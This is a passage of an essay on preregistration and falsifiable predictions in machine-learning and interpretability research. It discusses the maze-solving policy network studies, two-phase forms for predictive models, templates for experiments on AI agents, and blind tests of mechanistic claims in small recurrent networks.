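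If preregistration becomes a mark of prestige, supervisors may steer students towards confirmatory work that safely tests existing ideas. Zeny would welcome this, but a young field still needs hypotheses. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* responds to the concern better, arguing that a surprising result is far more credible if researchers label it as exploratory and then confirm it in a registered follow-up than if they vaguely present it as expected.

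Miriah Meyer, a visualization researcher and one of Besançon's co-authors, objects more fundamentally. Meyer argues that design work constantly changes direction, and that preregistration could harm it by imposing the values of hypothesis-testing on research with other aims. Besançon and colleagues recommend registration for controlled experiments, performance benchmarks and systematic surveys, but doubt its value for design studies and theory papers. By that standard, a researcher building a tool for browsing features could skip registration, but should consider it before claiming that the tool finds more faults than a rival tool.

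A strict plan might also tempt researchers to search for datasets that confirm their predictions, which is worse than misreporting what they predicted. Socart imagines two researchers, Ann and Bob, who both expect a certain training technique to beat its rivals. Ann finds that another technique wins on all three of her datasets and publishes that result as if she had predicted it. Bob gets the same result and looks for three other datasets on which his favourite wins. Bob's behaviour is worse because it misleads readers about the techniques, while Ann's misleads them only about her expectations. Zeny's solution is to let Ann reclassify her study as exploratory, which seems right, because a plan without that option pushes researchers towards doing what Bob did.

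Socart next imagines Hippocrates with ten wounded soldiers and two hypotheses, that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. Hippocrates looks at the soldiers, sees that only the second hypothesis fits, and registers only that one. His "prediction" describes what he has already seen, and the failed hypothesis goes unreported. Zeny would have him register before collecting any data. Socart points out that this allows only one registered study per dataset, and that few papers in the field introduce new datasets. Zeny thinks a push towards new test sets would be good.

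*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* would also require researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers can lie about this, but most who look at results before registering probably wouldn't, and a direct question makes it harder for them to forget the earlier prompts they tried. For interpretability, the possibility of looking before registering is the most serious of the objections, because released models are so easy to examine.

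Journals tend to print positive results. Socart argues that if this continues, preregistration will increase publication bias, because researchers will register small improvements that are almost sure to work. Negative results also take more effort to establish. A researcher can show that a technique can help with a task by finding one setting in which it does, but would have to try every setting to show that it cannot. Zeny admits this and claims only that reviewers cannot mark a study down for a negative result they have not seen. Narrow predictions avoid much of the difficulty. If a plan predicts that the technique will raise accuracy by two points on three named datasets, researchers can show that the prediction failed without trying other settings.

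*Flag-planting* means rushing to be first with an idea. Van Miltenburg's team hoped that registered reports would relieve the pressure to rush, but Socart thinks they would only move the race earlier. For example, Bob might register a good idea in an afternoon and never run the experiment, while Ann drops her own version because he registered first. If others may take up a registered idea, however, a richer lab could finish it before Bob does. Private registration prevents most of these problems. The Open Science Framework can keep a plan hidden for up to four years, and AsPredicted can do so indefinitely. Two teams might then unknowingly run the same study, but van Miltenburg's team points out that similar results from two independent studies are evidence that the finding is robust.

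Committing to predictions could increase p-hacking, because people who have gone on record may become invested in being right. Socart expects them to interpret results in their hypothesis's favour and to avoid the paperwork of registering a new one. Zeny answers only that the paperwork should be light. Socart may be right about the motive, but fixing the analysis in advance leaves people less room to act on it. Stating a probability also helps, because someone who wrote "60%" has less to defend than someone who wrote "we hypothesise".

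Socart argues that committing to predictions could reduce risk-taking, because checks that reduce false positives also tend to reduce true positives. Socart compares research to carrying something to a friend's house, where it makes sense to run with a sturdy bottle of olive oil but not with a fragile vase. Most language experiments are like the bottle, since they do little harm when they are wrong. Zeny agrees that exploration should continue wherever mistakes do little harm.

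Søgaard and colleagues therefore propose requiring registration only for confirmatory work where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as research on legal or medical decision systems. They add that very large training runs might qualify because they are hard to repeat. On this view, a curious finding about GPT-2 doesn't need to be registered, but a claim that a monitoring tool will catch a deployed model's deception probably does, since people may rely on it.

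### Plans that change with the work

Some studies are too open-ended for a fixed plan but too important to leave without a record. Researchers who work with interviews and observations face this problem constantly, because each interview can change the next one's questions. Haven and Van Grootel (2019), in *Preregistering qualitative research*, consider three reasons for thinking that such work cannot be preregistered:

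- It usually generates theories instead of testing them. They reply that a study without hypotheses still has aims, methods and reasons, all of which a researcher can write down.
- Its design has to stay flexible. They propose a living document that the researcher "freezes" more than once, so that readers can follow each change. A difference between the first version and the published study would not count as a mistake.
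- Its results depend on the interpreter. They consider this a reason in favour of registering, since a researcher who states their theoretical leanings at the start lets readers take them into account.

On their form, researchers state their initial expectations, how many interviews they plan and what will end data collection. One possible stopping point is "saturation", when new interviews no longer add themes.

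Someone reading through SAE features could use nearly the same form. Before opening the first feature, they would record what kinds they expect to find, how many texts they will read for each, and what would make them stop. After twenty features, they might freeze a second version with better categories. Besançon and colleagues repeat a slogan popular with advocates of preregistration, "a plan is not a prison", and compare this kind of log to an open laboratory notebook.

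Two other formats allow changes but control them more tightly. *Multi-Stage Registration* (2025) describes plans in which researchers leave the unpredictable parts open, work in stages such as collecting data, cleaning data and testing hypotheses, and can document changes between stages. In its example, a researcher recruited extra participants and removed some data before any analysis. With an ordinary registration, he could not show that he had made these choices before seeing their effect on the result.

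*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* suggests writing the rules for changes in advance. A plan might say that if a model gets under 20% of the pilot questions right, the researcher will give it more context, and if it gets over 90% right, they will switch to harder questions. This is the stricter format, since the pilot result decides the change and the researcher does not. It works only for changes that someone can foresee. (A later section covers a two-phase form for predictive models.)

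### When to stop exploring

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda divides a project into stages in *How I think about my research process*. After choosing a problem, the researcher explores to gain information, and only then tests hypotheses. A companion post, *My Research Process*, advises looking for unexplained anomalies before moving on, rather than moving on at the first plausible hypothesis. It also warns that people who keep changing direction without exploring anything properly learn nothing.

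A workable rule is to stop exploring when the researcher can write the sentence they want in the abstract and name a result that would make them delete it. If each new batch of texts still changes the label from "watermelon" to "large fruit" and back, a test is premature. It would probably fail, and another hour of reading would have shown why with less work. Exploring for too long is also a problem, because every text the researcher reads is one fewer to test on. It makes sense to set some texts aside on the first day, before there is any hypothesis.

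Modgil's project shows why the first plausible hypothesis may not be the one to test. In the first registered study, a network trained to predict fluid flow did not meet the criteria for organising its activity around physical quantities. But a comparison network, which predicted future frames of the flow, had an internal direction that tracked enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid swirls. Nobody had predicted this. Modgil stopped using the old test data, made two new datasets and committed to a "kill gate", a rule for dropping the lead unless it held on both.

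The direction tracked enstrophy much better in the trained network than in an untrained one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.83 and 0.42 on the first dataset, and 0.98 and 0.18 on the second, where every flow began with the same energy. Modgil kept exploring and found that networks that only redrew the present frame tracked enstrophy just as well, so the result did not depend on prediction. If Modgil had instead registered a comparison with untrained networks, it would probably have supported the obvious hypothesis that predicting the future teaches a network about enstrophy.

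### What is left to test when everything is public

When a study uses a public model such as GPT-2, the date on its plan cannot prove that nobody had examined the model beforehand. Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish between datasets, model outputs, and people's judgments of those outputs. They think it is usually fine to preregister a study that uses public datasets, provided that the outputs and judgments do not exist yet.

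This works less well for interpretability. A researcher who has explored a model has already produced many of its outputs and can produce more in seconds. The plan should therefore list what the researcher has already looked at, and the test should use something else. New prompts are the easiest choice, though prompts from the same template or source may share the quirks that led to the hypothesis. An intervention that nobody on the team has tried is better, as are ratings from people who have not seen the label. The researcher can also retrain the network from a different random initialization.

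That last option changed the result in Modgil. One registered hypothesis was that a common training penalty, meant to keep a network's activity varied, would make enstrophy less prominent by at least 0.20 in two types of network. Modgil tested this on newly trained networks, using sealed data that the software kept locked until the final evaluation. The drop was 0.34 in one type but only 0.15 in the other. On the same sealed data, the networks from the exploratory stage would have passed, with a drop of 0.26. Testing on new data alone would therefore have missed the variation between training runs.

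Modgil's third study had a similar outcome. A method for building adjustable "dials" into a network had worked in all three exploratory training runs of the final design, but in only three of five new runs, one short of the registered target. Few teams can afford to retrain a large language model five times, but a team without the money can still write down what it expects to find in a related model that none of its members have examined yet.

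## Writing predictions that can turn out wrong

A useful prediction rules out some results clearly enough that someone who dislikes the outcome still has to accept it. A team learns little from predicting that "the model represents its goals somehow", even if it has never examined the model, because almost any result would fit.

In 2023, researchers studying a small network that steers a mouse through mazes published a list of questions before they published their results, and readers replied with probabilities. Some of the questions now have clear answers, but others still have none, often because a definition was missing.

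### The mouse and the questionnaire

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward. The network receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses the moves of a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 area at the top right, and the network was rewarded when the mouse reached it. By the end, the mouse reached it reliably. But going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner took nearly the same moves, so nobody could tell from the training which of the two the network had learned. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right instead.

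The AI safety researcher Alex Turner led a team that studied the network's internals. Turner favours *shard theory*, the view that a trained network's decisions come from several influences whose strength varies with the situation, rather than from a single goal. Team members each recorded their own predictions throughout the project. In March 2023, before posting any results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, invited readers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers not to treat the announcement as a sign that the methods had worked. He also wrote that nobody should think less of someone who predicts wrongly than of someone who doesn't predict.

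Turner gave hindsight bias as a reason for recording predictions. The original evidence for this bias comes from experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. In one, people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas, and Fischhoff told different groups that it had ended in different ways. People who heard an ending rated it as more likely than people who heard none did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. In another, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth could detect this only because they had the original numbers. A note reading "this will probably work"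 would have been less useful, because its author could later take it to mean 55% or 95%.

### The parts of a usable prediction

About halfway through the maze network, its activations form 128 grids of numbers, called *channels*. Each grid is 16×16, for a total of 32,768 activations across all the channels, and positions in a grid roughly match positions in the maze. The team noticed that eleven channels had high values wherever the cheese was.

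It would be natural to say that "these channels represent the cheese", but this is hard to refute. If the mouse ignores the cheese, a researcher can say that the channels still represent it and that something else outweighed them. Six additions turn the statement into a prediction that could fail:

1. *A claim with consequences.* "The eleven channels affect the mouse's moves only by carrying the location of the cheese." If so, a researcher can overwrite them with values from a different maze, and the moves should stay the same as long as the cheese is in the same place in both.
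2. *A rival that expects something else.* "The channels also carry information about the walls." In that case, values from a different maze should disturb the moves even when the cheese is in the same place.
3. *A measured quantity.* Many mazes have a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese splits off from the path to the top-right corner. The researcher can count how often the swap changes the most probable move there.
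4. *A threshold.* "The move will change in under 10% of mazes when the cheese is in the same place, and in over 30% when it is somewhere else."
5. *A credence.* "70%."
6. *A resolution criterion.* "We will use the first 200 random mazes that have a decision square. A tie between two moves counts as a change. If the code fails on more than 20 mazes, the prediction is void."

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes nearly this experiment. The researchers reasoned that swaps from mazes with the cheese in the same place should change the move "only rarely", but gave no number. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere. They concluded that the channels work mainly by tracking the cheese and weakly through something else. That is a fair summary, but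 their prediction would have failed with a threshold of 10% and passed with one of 15%. Anyone who has seen the 11% result, including someone who uses 10% as an example, can no longer choose fairly between those thresholds.

The choice of quantity matters as well. In a second test, on 30 mazes, the team measured how far a swap shifted the probabilities of all the moves, and added eleven randomly chosen channels as a control:

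| Average shift in move probabilities | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

In the left-hand column, where the cheese is in the same place, swapping the cheese-tracking channels should have changed very little if the claim is right, but it disturbed the moves more than swapping random channels did. Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with a large effect on behaviour in general. They may be right, but they seem to have arrived at this explanation after seeing the result. A prediction about the ratio between the columns would have avoided the problem, because a general difference in strength affects both. The claim does quite well by that measure, because changing the cheese's location increased the disturbance by 43% for the cheese-tracking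 channels and reduced it by 10% for the random ones.

### Why a prediction needs a rival

One reader asked Turner whether the team had also written predictions of the form "if my assumption holds, I expect this, and if it doesn't, I expect that". The reader pointed out that someone who knows only that a prediction failed can easily explain the failure away and keep their favourite assumption.

Two hypotheses about the maze network lead to different predictions. If the network places one fixed value on the cheese and another on the corner, and discounts both for delay, then only the number of steps to the cheese should matter. Cheese just behind a wall should attract the mouse no more than cheese far across the maze that takes as many steps to reach. Shard theory led Turner's team to expect that the mouse would be more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even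 if the number of steps was the same. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking this.

Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner reported the check in a follow-up post. They ran the network on 10,000 random mazes, of which 5,239 had a decision square, and used various distances to predict whether the mouse would get the cheese. Always guessing that it would get the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. Removing the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowered this to 81.7%. On a second batch of 10,000 runs, removing that distance did not lower accuracy. They concluded that the evidence for this influence was weak.

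Grietzer and Turner found much stronger evidence for the effect of a different straight-line distance, from the cheese to the top-right corner. The simple rival doesn't predict this effect either. But they describe a modified rival that might account for it, in which the network values being near the corner on every turn, places extra value on reaching the cheese, and ignores that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubt that this version would survive a detailed comparison with the data, but they think it deserves a fair test. Their example shows that a rival has to be as specific as the claim, because "the network has a single goal" rules out little if anyone can choose the goal afterwards.

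### What readers expected and what the team found

Several readers posted answers, including Neel Nanda, who had already discussed the results with the team and tried to answer as if he had not. The table lists some of the items in shortened form.

| Prediction | Nanda | Other readers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching can cut cheese-seeking by at least 50% | no number | 85–92% | Yes |
| Patching can cut it by at least 99% | no number | 25–60% | Not shown |
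| Halfway through, a linear probe finds the cheese with over 70% accuracy | 60% | 60–80% | No accuracy in the paper |
| "We will conclude" that at least two sub-policies are at work, one for cheese and one for the corner | 65% | 60–85% | Yes, in the team's judgement |
| Editing at most 0.01% of activations can send the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes | 15% | 1–40% | Unclear |
| The network plans towards a single objective | 10% | 0.5–80% | No, in the team's judgement |
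| It has several goals that depend on context | 40% | 15–60% | Yes, in the team's judgement |
| It has something stranger than either | 50% | 5–99% | Unclear |
| Some influences on its decisions have an obviously interpretable form | 65% | 15–99% | Yes |

*Cutting cheese-seeking.* The team recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with the cheese present and again with it removed. They called the difference the "cheese vector" and subtracted it at every later step in that maze. Across 100 mazes, this cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 81% to 3%, a 96% reduction, and the mouse became more likely to head for the corner. Turner had asked how often the mouse gets the cheese, whereas this result measures the probability of a single move. The reduction is large enough that this mismatch hardly matters for the 50% threshold. The 90%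 threshold was probably met too, but the result doesn't support 99%.

A reader who had bet against the team could reasonably have disputed whether the cheese vector counted, because Turner had excluded "trivial" patches, such as copying in the network's activity from an identical maze with the cheese at the top right. Subtracting the cheese vector at the starting square gives exactly the activity of a maze without cheese, which does sound trivial. Turner argues that the method as a whole is not trivial, because the same vector also works when the mouse is elsewhere in the maze, where the arithmetic no longer guarantees this match. That seems right, but Mini and colleagues also found that subtracting the vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. Nanda had complained about the same exclusion for a different reason, since Nanda thought the interesting part was finding the smallest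 set of activations that would work.

To send the mouse elsewhere, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to a high value, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze. One activation in 32,768 is about 0.003%, well under the smallest threshold in the questionnaire. But the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and the paper doesn't give the share of mazes in which it worked.

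Mini and colleagues instead report the probability the network gave each move on the direct path to a target, averaged over the path and then over all the squares in a maze. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. These figures are hard to convert into what readers had forecast. If every move on a ten-move path has probability 0.695, the mouse goes straight to the target only about 3% of the time (0.695^10), although it could still get there after a detour. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so the team inferred that it had missed some of the network's cheese-tracking machinery.

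The paper concludes that the network pursues several goals depending on the context, mainly because the three distances predict fairly well when the mouse will go for the cheese. Nanda had given this answer 40%, less than the 60% another reader gave it. The reader who gave 80% to a single objective did badly.

Readers who favoured "something stranger" could still object, because in some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and the team admitted that it had first dismissed such cases as exceptions. Turner had not defined what would count as stranger, so nobody can tell how many exceptions would be enough. Nanda's 50% also mixed a prediction about the network with one about researchers, because it was partly based on a general expectation that people fail to find clean structure in networks "even if it's there". An easier question to settle would have been whether a model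 with two competing goals predicts the mouse's choices in new mazes better than the best single-goal model written down beforehand.

An appendix asked which distances would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, "controlling for the other factors on the list". Each item named a quantity and a direction, but Turner's team could not test these predictions with their data. One reader gave 92%, their highest figure, to the prediction that the mouse would take the cheese more often when it was fewer steps from the top-right square. This distance had the expected effect on its own, but the effect reversed when the regression included the other distances. Grietzer and Turner do not interpret the reversal, because the distances are too strongly correlated (0.886 for one pair) for a regression to separate their effects reliably.

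Editing mazes by hand worked better. When the team lengthened the path to the cheese and kept all the straight-line distances the same, the network became less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The same reader had given 40% to another prediction in the appendix, that steps seem to matter only because a longer path gives the mouse more chances to go wrong. The result counts against that prediction too, because the team measured the first move, before the mouse could have gone wrong.

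### How wording fails

Some of the readers' complaints were about the questions themselves, and most of the faults would have been cheap to fix.

Nanda gave 60% to the probe item but couldn't decide whether 70% accuracy was high or low. The item's wording leaves open how accuracy is measured. If the probe has to name the exact square on a 25×25 grid, 70% is impressive. If it has to get the row and the column right separately, 70% on each could mean that it finds the right square only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The difficulty of reaching 70% also depends on maze size, since small mazes are much easier than large ones.

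The item also has no baseline to compare the probe against. As another reader pointed out, the cheese has a different colour from everything else in the picture. A probe might therefore find it in the activity of an untrained network, or even in the raw pixels, so high accuracy would not show that training had taught the network to track it. A better version might read: "A linear probe will identify the cheese's exact square in at least 70% of 1,000 new full-sized mazes, and will beat the same probe on an untrained network by at least 20 points." The same reader had already improved the item by assigning an 80% probability to the claim that a probe would find the exact location with over 90% accuracy, in at least one layer and for all maze sizes.

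Two items used the phrase "We will conclude that...", one about the two sub-policies and the other about whether further training is a more promising way than editing to change how often the mouse goes for the cheese. Nanda asked what "more promising" and "we will conclude" meant. Another reader wrote "conclude what you want" where the percentage should have gone. With this wording, even a reader who understands the network perfectly has to guess the researchers' standards of evidence. It also lets people who favour one answer judge the result. Turner's team hoped to find several goals and decided that they had. They may well be right, but a reader who expected a single goal has no independent result to accept or dispute. The paper doesn't compare editing with further training, so it doesn't answer the second item.

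When no good measurement exists, it is better to name a judge than to leave the matter open. In a second questionnaire, about whether similar vectors would work in language models, Turner marked four items with the note "our qualitative judgment resolves this question". One reader responded by explaining that their numbers forecast how Turner would settle the questions, not how well the technique would eventually work. The note was candid, but two outside judges who had not seen anyone's predictions would have been better. Even a rule that looks precise can lead to a dispute, as happened with one of Stephen Casper's predictions, covered in a later section.

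Readers can interpret the same word in a prediction differently. Turner asked whether the team could easily retrain the network into "a pure cheese-agent" using less than 10% of the original compute. One reader gave a probability of 85% and another gave 0.001%, though they probably disagreed much less about the network itself. The second reader argued that a wide enough range of mazes would always include some that confused the agent, which suggests a very strict reading of "pure". Defining a pure cheese-agent as one that reaches the cheese in at least 95% of new mazes of the kinds used in training, with the cheese placed anywhere, would have removed most of the gap.

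Readers also had to decide what counts as an activation. Nanda noted that the editing item becomes much easier if every position in every channel counts separately. By that count, the team's edit changed 0.003% of the activations at that layer. If each channel counts as one activation, the same edit changed one in 128, or 0.8%, and missed two thresholds that it met under the first count.

Another prediction was that there would be "a substantial number" of easily interpreted channels after the network's first block of layers. One reader thought "substantial" probably meant too many and gave an 80% chance of at least five. The team's eleven channels would make that version correct if a layer in the second block counts as "after the first".

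People can read a question about thresholds in two ways. The network has a second output that estimates future reward. Turner asked readers how likely it was that the network's most probable move would also have the highest estimate at least 25% of the time, at least 50% of the time, and so on up to 99.5%. For decision squares, one reader answered 98%, 95%, 85%, 65% and 45%. Nanda answered 30%, 45%, 20%, 4% and 1%. Taken literally, Nanda's second answer can't be higher than the first, because anything that happens at least half the time also happens at least a quarter of the time. But Nanda's answers add up to 100%, so Nanda was probably dividing the probability among separate ranges. Anyone who scored both sets of answers by the same rule would be comparing answers to different questions. A worked example at the top of the form would have prevented this.

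*Questions that hint at the answer.* Turner wrote the questionnaire after the first phase of experiments. The item on interpretable influences gave the example of a positive activation that represents where the mouse is "trying" to go, such that changing the activation changes where the mouse goes. The team reported something very close to this later that month. Readers who took the example as a hint could have raised their probabilities without knowing anything about the network. Someone who already has results should probably ask a colleague who hasn't seen them to write the examples, or include examples of several different outcomes.

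### The team's own predictions

Turner promised that the team would post its own answers in a retrospective. The paper contains neither those answers nor scores for the people who replied, and the posts about the results include only some of Turner's own probabilities. For example, before looking for a vector that would attract the mouse to the top-right corner, Turner gave the first idea a 30% chance of working, and it worked. But Turner got carried away and recorded no prediction before trying to redirect the mouse through channel 55, which became one of the team's most striking results.

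Some of the published probabilities come with dated revisions. Turner first gave a 60% probability that adding or subtracting vectors could quickly change tendencies such as niceness in a language model. Turner lowered this to 35% on 4 March 2023, after a few other vectors had failed in the maze network, and raised it to 65% on 9 March, after new results and some reading of related work. These revisions record which evidence changed Turner's mind and by how much, which a single final figure of 65% would have hidden. The prediction is still imprecise because "quickly" and "niceness" have no agreed measure.

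Turner's best-specified prediction was about networks he had deliberately avoided looking at. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, which differed in the size of the top-right area where the cheese could appear, and Turner's team had studied one of them. Turner gave 80% to the cheese vector "visibly, obviously" working on at least 7 of the other 14. He roughly defined working to mean that, where the mouse would normally go to the cheese, subtracting the vector should substantially reduce the number of squares from which the network steers towards it.

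It worked on all the others, with two qualifications. One network never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to reduce, and Turner counted this as a vacuous success. Another went to the cheese so rarely that the result was ambiguous. Turner hadn't decided in advance how to count such cases, and "substantially" was still a matter of judgement. But the total is 12 even without those two networks, so the prediction holds however they are counted. The low threshold made the prediction easy to settle, but 80% on "at least 7" is compatible with expecting 8 successes or 14. If Turner had also given probabilities for at least 10 and at least 13, readers could have seen how surprising the result was. They would also have had to decide how to count the two networks, because whether the total reaches 13 depends on them.

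## Fixing the method before the result is seen

A prediction with a number, a threshold and a credence still commits its author to little if the author can choose afterwards how to obtain the number. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Suppose researchers want to know how well they can predict the spread of a social media post from facts about the person who wrote it. If they ask whether each post will get at least ten re-posts, the model is right almost 100% of the time. If they use the same data and type of model to predict how many re-posts each post will get, without excluding any posts, the model explains only about 35% of the variation (an R-squared of 0.35).

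The first result sounds so good because very few posts reach ten re-posts. If one in a hundred does, a program that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time. A researcher who had predicted "high accuracy" could try both versions, publish the one with the better result, and sincerely believe the other was a failed first attempt.

On three published forms, researchers commit to a method as well as a prediction. One is for predictive models, one for experiments in which AI systems are the subjects, and one for claims about mechanisms inside networks.

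### One form before training and one before testing

Researchers judge a predictive model by how well it forecasts new cases. They usually fit several candidate models to a training set, choose one using a validation set, and score the chosen one on a test set. They are supposed to use the test set only once. If they adjust the model after a disappointing score and test again, the new score is likely to be too high, because they have started fitting the model to the test set.

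An ordinary preregistration would make them name the model at the start, before they have tried any. Hofman and colleagues avoid this by splitting the plan in two. Researchers complete phase A before any training, and phase B after training and validation but before they open the test set. The example answers below, slightly shortened, are for predicting who survived the *Titanic*:

| Phase | Question | Example answer |
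|---|---|---|
| A | What is the outcome? | Survived or died |
| A | Which features will you use? | All 11, with an automatic method for selecting among them |
| A | How will you build the test set? | Set aside a random 20% of passengers |
| A | Will you filter or transform the data? | Remove passengers with missing values |
| A | How will you measure success? | Precision among the 100 passengers rated most likely to survive |
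| A | What baseline will you use? | Logistic regression on the same features |
| B | Which method did you choose, and how did you train it? | A random forest of 100 trees, with random seed 42 |
| B | Have you accessed the test data? | No |
| B | Do you plan any further analyses? | Accuracy by sex and class |
| B | What has changed since phase A? | Dropped two features, sex and age |

The last answer shows why the question is useful. Sex and age probably had a large effect on who got into a lifeboat, so a reader would want to know why the researcher dropped them.

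Before phase A, researchers may check each variable for missing values and odd ranges, but they should not yet look at how the features relate to the outcome. In their study, Hofman and colleagues enforced this by shuffling each column of the practice data independently. Participants could see how many teenagers skipped breakfast, but not whether those teenagers were unhappier. A researcher planning a circuit study could similarly check that the model completes the prompts correctly, then register phase A before ablating anything.

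### What six students did with the forms

Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the forms in 90-minute video sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey of American 12th-graders, using up to 24 variables such as sleep, homework and smoking. The survey offered twelve possible measures of depression, including agreement with "Life often seems meaningless" and "It feels good to be alive", and the six students chose four different ones.

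Most students found phase A easy to fill in, but several treated it as a list of options to try. The researchers had to remind several students to commit to their variables or to how they would transform the data, and more than one to settle on an approach before training. One student wanted to register both classification and regression, a choice that greatly changes the re-post result. Another considered registering two ways of filling in missing answers. A third planned to merge the answers into two groups and needed a reminder to say where the dividing line would be.

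The student labelled P4 registered a plan to replace missing answers with the average. During training, P4 came to think the most common answer would be better, but kept the average because of the plan. The protocol would have allowed P4 to switch and declare the change in phase B, because nobody had opened the test set yet.

At the end, the researchers asked what each student would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan, though they might look for the cause. The other three said they would change something and use the test data again. P1 would try a smaller network, P2 would try other settings and combinations of features, and P6 wanted to see whether changes improved the test score. P1 had skipped validation and seen accuracy fall from about 91% on the training data to 34% on the test data, and so had particular reason to be tempted. P1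 and P6 also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration, which would defeat its purpose.

Five of the six students saw some value in the protocol. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the forms improved anyone's results. But it does suggest that many people will fill in a form vaguely if nobody is watching, since even these students needed prompting. A simpler alternative to having a researcher watch is to have a colleague try to write the analysis code from the form alone. Any question the colleague has to ask identifies a choice the form leaves open.

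In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about the same project, Jessica Hullman warns against treating preregistration as a stamp of good science. One student pointed out that people could lie about what they had already tried or how they had split the data, and Hullman agrees that the protocol is "still an honor system". Preregistration is probably most useful to people who want to protect themselves from unintentional overfitting.

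### Experiments in which an AI system is the subject

The depression study at least had a fixed set of survey answers. Researchers who run psychology experiments or economic games on language models write their own prompts and generate their own data, so almost everything can move. Michelle Vaccaro's template, in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, therefore asks for details that a form for human experiments would not include:

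- *The exact model.* Researchers give the dated version, because "GPT-4" covers several, and the date of access, because a provider can change a model without renaming it. For a model with public weights, they identify the exact file and any compression applied to it.
- *The full prompts.* These must be word for word, including system instructions and worked examples, since small changes in formatting can change a model's behaviour.
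- *The settings and budget.* These include how random the outputs are, how long they can be, and how many retries the model gets. Allowing more room for reasoning in one condition could produce the expected difference by itself.
- *Refusals and malformed answers.* Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 moral dilemmas and makes the selfish choice in 28 of the other 70. It is selfish 40% of the time if the researcher excludes refusals, and 28% if refusals count as answers.
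- *The judge.* If another language model scores the answers, the researcher also fixes that model's version and prompt, and says what happens when judges disagree.
- *The pilot history.* Besides disclosing their pilot work, researchers confirm that they have not started collecting the data for the test.

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro ran a simulation on *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. For example, people first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 miles tend to guess a greater length than people first asked whether it is longer than 500 miles. Psychologists measure anchoring with an index on which 0 means no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

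Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, well beyond the human range. A researcher could pick three models from different companies, report that all show human-like anchoring, and present this as a robustness check.

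Some of this range probably doesn't come from the kind of flexibility that preregistration is meant to control. Each specification covers one model and one question, so part of the spread may be real differences between models or between questions. The simulation does show that "language models exhibit anchoring" is too vague to test until someone says which models, questions and prompts it covers. It does not show how often an honest researcher would reach a wrong conclusion, and Vaccaro presents it only as an illustration.

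A researcher who registers a single specification might happen to pick an unusual one, as with Mahale's circuits. Vaccaro suggests registering a set of specifications and a rule for combining their results. Researchers would then have to report the result of every one. A finding that holds in all three registered models is much stronger evidence than one that holds in three of six models when the other three go unreported.

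### Testing a mechanism on networks that did not exist

Researchers who study small networks can rule out an early look at the test models by registering first and training those models afterwards. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, builds this into a pipeline called Predict-Intervene-Validate:

1. *Predict.* The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers the exact test before generating any test data, and applies it blind to new networks.
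2. *Intervene.* The researcher changes the mechanism directly, for example by editing weights or holding an activation at a fixed value. This stage needs controls and a range of strengths, so that the researcher can see whether larger changes have larger effects.
3. *Validate.* The researcher checks whether the claim still holds under different conditions, without adjusting any settings to suit them.

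Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, small networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state after each. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of that state that stay stable whatever the input. A companion paper, Bugaud's *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, explains why stability can matter. If the task is to say whether "ab" has appeared yet, the answer stays "yes" once it has. If the network's state then enters a region it can't leave, the network keeps giving the right answer however long the sequence gets.

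The registered test did very well on 300 newly trained networks, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. At the cut-off fixed in advance, 97.8% of the networks it picked out were correct picks, and it found 92.0% of those it should have found. In the second stage, all 393 edits aimed at the mechanism caused the expected break. In the third, the claim held in 160 of 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale, with all settings frozen. (If those cases were independent, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2%.)

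Bugaud had also tested other ideas, and 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses missed their registered thresholds. Knowing about these failures makes the other reported numbers easier to believe, because readers can judge whether luck explains them. If the thresholds had been lax enough for a false hypothesis to pass 10% of the time, one or two of the fifteen would have passed by luck, but a score of 0.97 on 300 new networks is very hard to explain that way.

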